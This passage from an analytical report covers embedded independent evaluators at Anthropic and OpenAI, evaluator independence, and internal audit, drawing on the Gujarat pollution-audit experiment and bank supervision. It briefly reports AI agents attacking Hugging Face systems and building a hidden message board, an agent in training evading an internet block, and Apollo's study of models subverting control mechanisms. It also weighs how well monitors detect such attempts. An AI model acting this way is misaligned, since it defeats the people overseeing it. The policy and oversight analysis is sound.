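The signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as well as staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, all of whom signed in a personal capacity. Evaluators would benefit from better access and secure funding, but most of the conditions would also help readers who trust neither the evaluators nor the companies, by making it easier to see what the evaluators examined and who might have influenced them.

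The Forum had already published its voluntary standard, AEF-1. The letter names it as an example of terms that the industry could standardise and enforce, and lists early uses by METR, SecureBio and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave. Evaluators can use such a standard even when they do not get all of its terms. For instance, SecureBio disclosed that it had four days with Astra, and readers can judge that figure better by comparing it with the 20 days in the standard.

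OpenAI published its own expectations on 22 September. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), they cover four areas of testing and seven principles, including time for the company to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A short delay can protect users while engineers repair a flaw, but unless evaluators also test the repaired version, it can leave the public with an account of a system that no longer exists, as in the July pilot.

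### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. This access was broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes it as the highest of three tiers:

- In the lowest tier, organisations such as SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish their findings.
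- Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without asking permission.
- The highest tier adds access like an employee's. METR was the only organisation in it.

Anthropic's employees may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged communications and details of model architecture. This should help METR learn about changes early. For example, if an employee mentions in conversation that a filter has stopped working, an evaluator may save weeks of searching.

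METR may publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted information. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of Anthropic's information could help malicious people or competitors, so the company shows it to evaluators and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

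Anthropic also says that evaluators need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Its lowest tier does not meet that standard because the company can block publication. A bad finding from SecureBio might therefore never reach the public, so an absence of published problems in that tier is not evidence of safety.

### The first large result, and the missing evidence

METR's most substantial published result from this kind of access is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, starting two months before the announcement. Anthropic gave them measurements from training, figures on computing power, test scores of internal models and forecasts for future ones, and let them interview employees.

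METR judged that AI's contribution to research was probably the main reason the pace of progress had roughly doubled, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. An outsider could hardly have reached these conclusions from public models. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, observed that the acceleration is visible only when the data include internal models. Mowshowitz adds that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up, which suggests that the access changed the team's mind.

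The public cannot check most of this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, not just the narrow categories in its October announcement. It left METR's main conclusions about risk untouched but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR reports that Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential material from helping competitors advance faster. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers have to take one of the most important findings largely on trust.

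METR published a table listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. METR concluded that the public had to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal for a question this important.

METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had avoided this difficulty. It states that, except where noted, none of the participating companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions. METR was studying rogue agents in that report, and much of the evidence came from tests and incidents. In the later assessment, it was studying how quickly Anthropic could improve its models, and the evidence needed for that is also what a competitor would most want. The same conflict will probably arise in further assessments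 of research acceleration, whatever access the evaluators get.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on 16 November. It had reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs.

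Apollo has the most fully described assignment. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets its goal as finding out whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control mechanisms, or those of their successors. Apollo and OpenAI built the work around four claims, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists:

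1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert these mechanisms.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

An evaluator who starts from claims knows what evidence would count against the developer. A reward that favoured disabling a monitor would contradict claim 1, and a single confirmed attempt in the company's logs would contradict claim 3. An evaluator with a vaguer task, such as "assess alignment", could produce a long list of observations without reaching a conclusion.

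The claims also depend on one another. Suppose a model made five attempts at subversion during internal use, and monitoring had an independent 80% chance of catching each one. Monitoring would miss all five only about 0.03% of the time (0.2^5), so a clean record would be strong evidence that there had been no such attempts. If the chance of catching each attempt were only 10%, monitoring would miss all five 59% of the time (0.9^5), and a clean record would be very weak evidence. A model that hides one attempt well would probably hide the next, so even the 0.03% is too low. Apollo can't give much weight to a clean record under claim 3 until it has tested claim 4.

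Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and detectability. It can see training data, code, checkpoints and records of how OpenAI intervened in training, but only for the models, periods and questions the two have agreed on. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI has agreed not to withhold anything simply because it is unfavourable.

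Apollo must follow special rules when it uses what employees say. It can speak freely only to people OpenAI has approved in advance, and if another employee approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Suppose an approved engineer mentions that a team skipped a safety check in August. Apollo can publish this if it finds independent proof, such as a log, or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Requiring proof or confirmation protects OpenAI from having mistaken gossip published, but an employee's warning may never reach the public if no record supports it.

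Transluce agreed to a six-week pilot, starting in early December, to examine whether OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff, whom OpenAI must approve, can use a handful of models, including at least one purely internal model, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also see selected evaluations, many transcripts and the documents for OpenAI's safety cases.

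Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings. Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models.

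METR plans two assessments. In the first, it will look for misaligned behaviour, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which models learn from rewards). METR sets its own priorities within that run. In the second, it would test the monitoring system again, but METR and OpenAI were still discussing the scope in November. If this assessment covers the same weaknesses, it could show whether the July repairs worked.

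Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internals of models during training and help correct unwanted behaviour. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That seems fair, because someone who helps repair a model is poorly placed to judge it afterwards, however useful the repairs are.

| Arrangement | Team and time | What evaluators can examine | Contact with employees | Publication |
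|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July 2026 | One researcher each, for three weeks | Monitoring code and documentation | Some technical staff | Broad summary, with no independent right to disclose redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Six people | Much the same tools as the company's risk teams | Staff may share as with a colleague | No company veto, and METR may criticise redactions |
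| Apollo at OpenAI, November 2026 | Six people for four months | Agreed models, periods and questions | Staff approved in advance | Two reports, with limits on supporting evidence |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Six weeks | A handful of models and selected evaluations | Researchers approved in advance | One report, with nothing on internal-only models |

*Terms of four arrangements for embedded evaluators.*

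### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Critics said these terms fell short of Altman's pledge. Von Arx said the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. An evaluator with access could notice staff discussing worries that nobody would think to put in a formal document.

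Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects to OpenAI's control over who takes part, whom they meet and what they see. It also compares METR's assignment with METR's October proposal, which said that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the November assessment would be less expansive than METR's proposal. The parent company of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but OpenAI's footnote supports the criticism.

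Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements, since nobody forced the company to choose credible partners and give them worthwhile questions, but he concludes that they do not fulfil Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the pledge.

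OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can seek formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to the safety claims under review.

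The company has a point about standards, since the Forum's letter sets out demands from evaluators and their supporters that developers have not agreed to. Reuters has also reported that developers worry about evaluators taking secrets to competitors, which is reasonable given that METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. But Anthropic managed the same risk with a short list of exceptions, whereas OpenAI mostly lists what evaluators may see. A list of exceptions lets an evaluator follow an unexpected clue without first persuading the company that it matters, as a list of permissions would require.

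The terms also let Transluce, within limits, publish a critical report and take a complaint about access straight to a board committee, which an ordinary employee normally cannot do. The criticism of the access is correct on the evidence so far, but whether the assessments are useful will depend on how OpenAI answers requests for more access.

### Whether small teams can keep up

Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, wrote in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argued that employee-level access comes with as many documents as an employee receives, and that a small team will spend most of its time keeping up with them. He compared this with security audits of large companies, in which two auditors find real problems in the areas they have time to examine and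 learn nothing about the rest.

The Hugging Face investigation involved more material than its three investigators could read in the time they had. If they had divided up the agents' 70,000 messages and files and spent one minute on each, they would have needed 49 eight-hour days. OpenAI first offered them two days on site and eventually allowed six. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research later said that the analysis they got from AI agents was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

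Evaluators can read a sample instead, as METR plans to do with OpenAI's largest training run. This works well for common problems but badly for rare ones. If one record in a thousand shows a serious problem, a random sample of 300 has a 26% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.999^300). A team would have to read about 3,000 to raise the chance to 95%. Searching for suspicious words or actions can improve the odds, but only for problems the team has thought of, and few people would have thought to look for a message board that agents had built for themselves.

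A narrow question makes the work manageable, and so does dividing it among several groups, as OpenAI has done. But some problems may fall outside every group's assignment. None of the four assignments focuses on how employees respond to an alert, which is what went wrong at OpenAI in June. Transluce plans to study a related part of OpenAI's decision-making in 2027, namely how the company uses test results when deciding whether to release a model.

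Being inside the company does not make a review much quicker either. METR's assessment of research acceleration took 78 days. If material changes average one a month, there is only about an 8% chance that none occurs in that time. METR's question suited a long review better than most, because a new model adds a point to a trend without making the earlier points wrong. A finding that one model is safe could be out of date before the evaluators had finished writing. Evaluators can at least publish sooner after a review ends. METR took a week, compared with 72 days for the pilot at OpenAI.

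Larger teams would help, but they may be hard to recruit. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers and considers the slow growth in the number of qualified evaluators its most immediate concern. METR is also the only organisation in both companies' programmes, so a new assessment at one company may take staff away from its work at the other.

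Under OpenAI's new agreements, Transluce's six weeks run into January 2027, and Apollo's four months will end in March at the earliest. Until then, the published evidence on embedded evaluation comes mainly from METR's assessment at Anthropic and the summary of the July pilot. Transluce's published report will also leave out any findings on internal-only models, the kind that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

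## Keeping reviewers independent over time

When these first assignments end, OpenAI will decide whom to invite back. Evaluators who hope to return have a reason to be agreeable, even if nobody asks them to be. They will also know OpenAI's systems and people well by then, which should make a second review better informed but may make it less sceptical.

### Financial, organisational and intellectual independence

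Reviewers are financially independent if their income does not depend on whether the developer likes their conclusions. They are organisationally independent if the developer cannot appoint, direct or dismiss them. They are intellectually independent if they choose their own methods and form their own judgement instead of adopting the developer's assumptions. Reviewers can have one kind of independence without the others. For example, a charity might pay all of an evaluator's costs while the evaluator still needs the developer's permission to enter the building.

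Repeat business weakens financial independence. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the evaluator's worry to CNBC (2026) as "Is my business going to dry up?" Suppose a firm charges $1 million for a yearly review and hopes to keep the client for four more years. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the client by 20 percentage points, publishing it costs the firm an expected $800,000 in fees. A firm with no prospect of further work would not face this loss.

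Evaluators who take no money from a developer can still depend on it for access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. A developer also controls the careers of the employees whom evaluators need to interview. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three employees. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI told CNBC that the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. When employees won't talk, an evaluator can lose much of its access even if its contract doesn't change.

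People also move between developers and evaluators. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Experience at a developer helps a reviewer know where to look, but a former employee may still own shares in the company or hold the same views as old colleagues about which risks are serious. A reviewer who hopes to work for a developer later has a reason to avoid offending it now.

Familiarity mainly affects intellectual independence. A reviewer new to OpenAI might ask why on-call staff can let a hacking test continue after an alert. After a year of hearing that most alerts are false, the reviewer may stop asking. This is hard to prevent because the reviewer also needs that year to learn which alerts are false.

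### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring highly polluting plants to file a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the plant and the state regulator. The rules looked strict because audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, the regulator could strike off auditors for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

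Regulators, auditors and plants nevertheless agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 plants that qualified for the study in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half at random for the new arrangement, which covered the audits of 2009 and 2010, and the others kept the old one. The new arrangement had four parts:

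1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Auditors knew the odds of a repeat check but not where one would happen.
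4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants under the old arrangement. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors had placed 73% of plants just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. An auditor can invent a reading slightly below the limit without measuring anything, and it probably attracts less attention than a very clean one.

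Across all pollutants, auditors under the old arrangement falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and these firms reported more honestly at plants that had neither chosen nor paid them. The improvement therefore did not come only from replacing worse auditors with better ones. Some false reporting continued under the new arrangement, where auditors placed 39% of plants just under the limit for soot and dust, compared with 14% in the repeat checks.

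About six months after the last audits, surveyors found that the new arrangement had also reduced the plants' average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the plants with the highest readings. Those plants faced the greatest risk from honest reports because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants.

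Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as one package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat checks, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. With repeat checks alone, plants would keep choosing lenient auditors, so auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. They also found some evidence, though not from the randomized comparison, that paying auditors for accuracy led to a further improvement in the second year.

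### What transfers to AI

The most useful finding for AI is that the same firm can report differently depending on who chooses and pays it. People can therefore worry about an evaluator's incentives without accusing its staff of dishonesty. Before the experiment, Gujarat already limited audit firms to three years with the same client, and auditors still misreported. Such a limit does little if the client can choose another lenient firm when the first reaches it.

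Repeat checks would be easier for some AI tests than for pollution, because a plant's emissions vary from day to day, while a second team can run the same test on an exact copy of a saved model. Judgements are harder to check, because two competent teams might read the same transcripts and disagree about whether a model is hiding its goals. If a fund paid them for agreeing, each would have a reason to guess what the other would say.

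Random assignment works only if the auditors can do one another's jobs. SecureBio's biologists, for example, could not take over an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring code. Even if a central fund paid evaluators, they would still depend on the developer for access, and the developer could answer questions slowly or interpret an access agreement narrowly. More honest reports might not change developers' behaviour either. Gujarat's regulator could shut plants down, but a developer in a voluntary assessment may face only bad publicity.

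The experiment also provides little evidence about friendship between reviewers and the people they review. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological work suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their results show that incentives still matter, but Gujarat's auditors were supposed to spend only about three days a year at each plant, whereas METR's team has desks at Anthropic.

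### Inspectors who stay for years

Resident bank examiners, who work inside large banks, are a closer comparison. Anthropic has also made this comparison, according to Jacob Krell's comments in Global Security Mag, but Krell points out that large banks have teams of examiners whose members rotate.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine its supervision of banks. His 2009 report, based largely on interviews with the bank's staff, described supervisors who deferred too much to the banks they oversaw. One employee said this capture had been visible within three weeks of starting the job. US bank supervisors generally move the lead examiners of large banks every five years, which would be far too slow if deference can set in within weeks. But Beim's evidence came from people looking back after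 the crisis, and examiners may have been deferring to cautious managers at the Fed as much as to bankers they liked.

State and federal examiners take turns inspecting some banks on a fixed schedule. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) found that federal examiners lowered these banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. Because the schedule determined who inspected when, the difference is unlikely to come from changes in the banks. The study compares agencies, not examiners with different lengths of service, but it shows how a second reviewer can reveal that the first is lenient.

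The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission posts resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. To protect their objectivity, it has long limited how long they can stay at one plant, normally to seven years. The limit reflects a judgement that both closeness to a plant and distance from it are useful, but it isn't evidence that inspectors' judgement gets worse after seven years.

There is more evidence on financial auditors, and much of it favours long service. Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002) found lower-quality accounts at companies whose audit firm had served only two or three years than at those whose firm had served four to eight. They found no decline in quality at nine years or more. Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent accounts were more likely in an audit firm's first three years with a client. New auditors know less about where a company's problems might be. These studies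 could exaggerate the benefit of experience, because companies in trouble may be more likely to change auditors.

Other studies point the other way. Singer and Zhang (2018) found that the longer an audit firm had served, the longer errors in the accounts went undiscovered. In China, where audit partners must rotate, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found that departing partners made more corrections in their final year, and their successors made more in their first. Partners seem to take more care when they know someone else will soon look at their work. Kwon, Lim and Simnett (2014) found that when South Korea required companies to change their whole audit firm, fees rose but quality did not clearly improve.

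Together, these results support changing the lead reviewer while keeping the organisation and its records. An organisation that evaluates AI could replace the head of its team at a developer every two years, with a one-month overlap between the old and new heads. The new head would learn where the records are and which staff to ask, but would have no past conclusions to defend. Some knowledge of AI systems also goes out of date quickly, so a newcomer may have less to catch up on than one at a nuclear plant that has hardly changed in 20 years.

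### Who pays AI evaluators

Evaluators in 2026 have very different sources of income, but all of them have something to lose if a developer stops cooperating.

| Evaluator | Who pays for its reviews | What a developer could withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors | Access to unreleased models, and free computing |
| Apollo Research | Generally the developer, at a market rate | Fees and access |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Fees, access and other business |
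| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | Voluntary cooperation |

*Sources of money and dependence for four evaluators.*

METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, but companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it free access and tokens, the units in which developers measure use of their models. An early METR statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, already mentioned compute credits from companies. Donors could replace most of this help, but they cannot buy access to a model that its developer has not released. A METR (2026) funding update reports commitments of around $71 million over six months, and the roughly $400,000 of credits that OpenAI provided for the Hugging Face investigation is less than 1% of that.

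The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, criticized METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. This answers only part of the criticism, because METR could still take money from Anthropic's outside investors. METR could answer more of it by publishing which of its large donors hold shares in the developers it reviews. Sharing friends or beliefs with Anthropic's staff is a weaker kind of conflict, and a strict rule against it would exclude much of the field.

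Apollo Research takes the opposite view of payment in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), arguing that evaluators should earn a fair market rate, as they would in an established industry. It refuses fees that depend on the result, as well as grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in an organisation must stay out of its evaluation. These rules prevent a developer from rewarding a particular finding, but Apollo could still lose future contracts over an unwelcome one. Apollo's current pilot builds on its earlier joint work with OpenAI, including stress tests of training methods meant to prevent scheming. That experience should help Apollo recognise weaknesses in those methods, but it may also make Apollo slower to question an approach it helped to develop.

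Accenture has more at stake. Anthropic pays it directly for the evaluation work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. According to Anthropic's announcement, their separate commercial partnership promotes uses of Claude in finance, health care and government. Accenture therefore appears to fail the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the company they evaluate.

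There is evidence from credit ratings that such business affects reviewers' judgments. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake. They also cite a study of a single agency, whose internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team that dealt with customers. Accenture could reduce the problem by separating its evaluators' pay and promotion from its sales to Anthropic, although the same executives would still benefit from both.

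A possible buyout is another source of pressure on Goodfire, whose work at OpenAI resembles contract work. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the interest still gives it a reason to stay attractive to OpenAI.

### Pooled money, rotation and other remedies

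Anthropic says it pays Accenture directly because the work is urgent, and that funding should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". In a pool, developers might each contribute a fixed share of their training spending, and a separate body would pay the evaluators, so a developer could no longer punish an evaluator by cancelling its fee. But if contributions are voluntary, a developer that dislikes a report can leave the pool. Multi-year commitments would help with this. If the developers run the pool, they can also favour lenient evaluators together, which a board without developers would help prevent.

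If a third party assigns evaluators, developers can't choose their own. Andrew Freedman, head of the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on the labs for revenue may "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their favour. Fathom wants governments to license evaluators. A licence can keep out incompetent firms, but certification did not keep Gujarat's auditors independent. If developers can choose any licensed evaluator, they can still look for the most lenient one. An assigning body could instead keep a list of qualified evaluators for each subject, such as biology or monitoring, and choose from it at random.

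Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop developers from shopping for favourable auditors, and cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between companies and auditors. US law already makes senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving the supervisor before working for a bank they examined. However, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) found that more staff left bank regulators for the industry when enforcement was stricter, which suggests that banks were hiring them for their knowledge rather than rewarding leniency. AI skills date quickly, so a year's absence can set a person back. A rule could instead let former employees review other developers at once and make them wait only before reviewing their old one. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

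Disclosure is the easiest remedy for conflicts of interest, and Brundage and colleagues want it to be mandatory for financial relationships. It lets readers judge a report in light of its author's interests, but it doesn't remove those interests. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), advisers who disclosed a conflict gave more biased advice than those who did not, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. Disclosure should therefore be required in addition to limits on conflicts.

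One lenient report is easier to notice when there are several evaluators. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* says that Anthropic expects developers to work with several at once, and that its deal with Accenture is not exclusive. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight. But evaluators check one another only if their work overlaps. OpenAI gave its four assessors different assignments, so a lenient conclusion by one might never be compared with a stricter one by another. Randomly repeating 20% of the tests, as in Gujarat, would provide some overlap without doubling the work.

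### Whether there are enough experts

The main objection to strict independence rules is that they would exclude people whom nobody can yet replace. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. Many people who understand how the largest models are trained learned it at a developer, so a rule against past ties would remove some of the best reviewers. The reviewers who remained might be independent but easier to mislead.

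The terms of a rotation rule affect how much expertise is available. Suppose there are 60 qualified reviewers, and each must stop reviewing all developers for one year after every two years of work. On average, only 40 would be available. If they only had to switch developers after two years, all 60 could keep working, though they would need time to learn about a new company. Developers would also worry more about their secrets reaching competitors, so confidentiality rules would have to be stricter.

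Supporters of strict rules can reply that better terms attract more reviewers. In Gujarat, once the central pool offered a fee that covered the work, more auditors applied than the experiment needed. Money is also coming into AI evaluation. CNBC reports that Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million. But Gujarat's auditors were already qualified, and higher pay will not produce experienced AI evaluators within a few months. METR has had trouble hiring even with far more money than before.

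Several rules need hardly any extra people. An evaluator can immediately refuse fees tied to results, publish its donors' conflicts of interest and keep shareholders off its teams. Repeating a fifth of the tests would take up to about a fifth more testing time. A seven-year limit like the one for nuclear inspectors would not yet have affected METR's work on GPT-4 and Claude, which became public in March 2023. Long bans on moving between developers and evaluators can wait until there are enough people to replace those the bans would exclude.

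## Oversight inside the company by people outside the development team

Internal reviewers already have the access that outside evaluators must negotiate for, and they can learn about a change while engineers are still planning it. But they either work for the organisation they are judging or can be removed by it.

### Hearing early and objecting freely

Early knowledge helps an oversight body only if it acts on that knowledge promptly. A committee that meets quarterly gains little from hearing sooner if it waits until its next meeting to act.

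Internal oversight also depends on people sharing information within the company, which did not happen with the agents' message board at OpenAI. Even an internal body that works close to a problem may still depend on somebody to report it.

Internal reviewers may also find it harder to object. Executives usually set their budgets and decide their promotions, and employees often own shares that gain value when a product succeeds. Three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 had raised safety concerns in a letter to its board and safety committees, according to Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές*. OpenAI denies that the concerns had anything to do with the dismissals. Directors don't depend on a manager for a salary, but they hear of most problems from the executives they oversee.

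### Design choices

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out five questions for a company creating a board: what it is responsible for, what legal structure it has, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and what resources it gets. The paper offers options rather than recommending one design. The last two questions are the ones to ask first, because a company can easily announce an impressive list of members while leaving the answers to those questions vague.

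| Design | Formal power | Who chooses the members | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee | Delay a release or overrule executives | The company's or parent's directors | Part-time members who rely on executives' reports |
| Trust that appoints directors | Change who sits on the board | Usually the existing trustees | No direct say over a release |
| Internal audit | Inspect records and report to directors | Directors approve the head | Cannot stop anything itself |
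| Cross-company release board | Approve or refuse releases by either company | Both companies | A company can go ahead without asking |

*Four designs for oversight inside or between companies.*

These designs can support one another. A committee with the power to stop a release needs someone to tell it when staff have broken a rule. Internal auditors can do this, but they need someone with the power to act on what they find.

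### Internal audit

Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that auditors who report to the board rather than to senior managers could find ineffective safety practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set a rule that auditors could check. The company says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that automated alerts now page its staff when a model does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Auditors could list every such alert since August, compare the time of each page with the time of the pause, and ask for an explanation wherever the gap exceeded 30 minutes. They could then report the failures to the directors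 and check later whether managers had corrected them.

An incident on 20 September, in which an agent in training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot, would be worth including in an audit. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Whether the delay broke the rule depends largely on how OpenAI graded the alert, which an auditor could find out from the records.

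Auditors can find some serious gaps without knowing much about AI. Before July, OpenAI monitored the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but it did not run the monitors on the hacking tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. An auditor could have noticed this by comparing a list of risky activities with a list of monitored ones. OpenAI later estimated that the monitoring system it had by August would have paged its security team more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

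Schuett also warns that audits add friction, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. Capture is less likely if directors, rather than the chief executive, set the head auditor's pay and decide on any dismissal.

The practical arrangements were still unsettled more than two years after Schuett's article. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers what auditors should cover beyond tests of models, how much technical information they need, whether to use employees or an outside firm, and how often to audit. Employees can more easily handle secrets, but their careers depend on the company. An outside firm is less dependent because it has other clients, but it has to learn how the developer works. Frequent audits stay relevant for longer but take more of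 engineers' time.

### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before either company released them. A joint board can catch risks that one company has reason to overlook, and it suits arrangements where one company builds a model and the other puts it into products.

In June 2024 the New York Times reported a claim by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo that Microsoft had quietly tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022, without the joint board's approval. Kokotajlo said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

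Microsoft at first told the newspaper that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it reversed itself and said that further investigation had found a small Bing trial that mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. Microsoft said the board had not reviewed the trial beforehand but had approved it later. OpenAI answered the article's broader criticisms with a general defence of its safety record.

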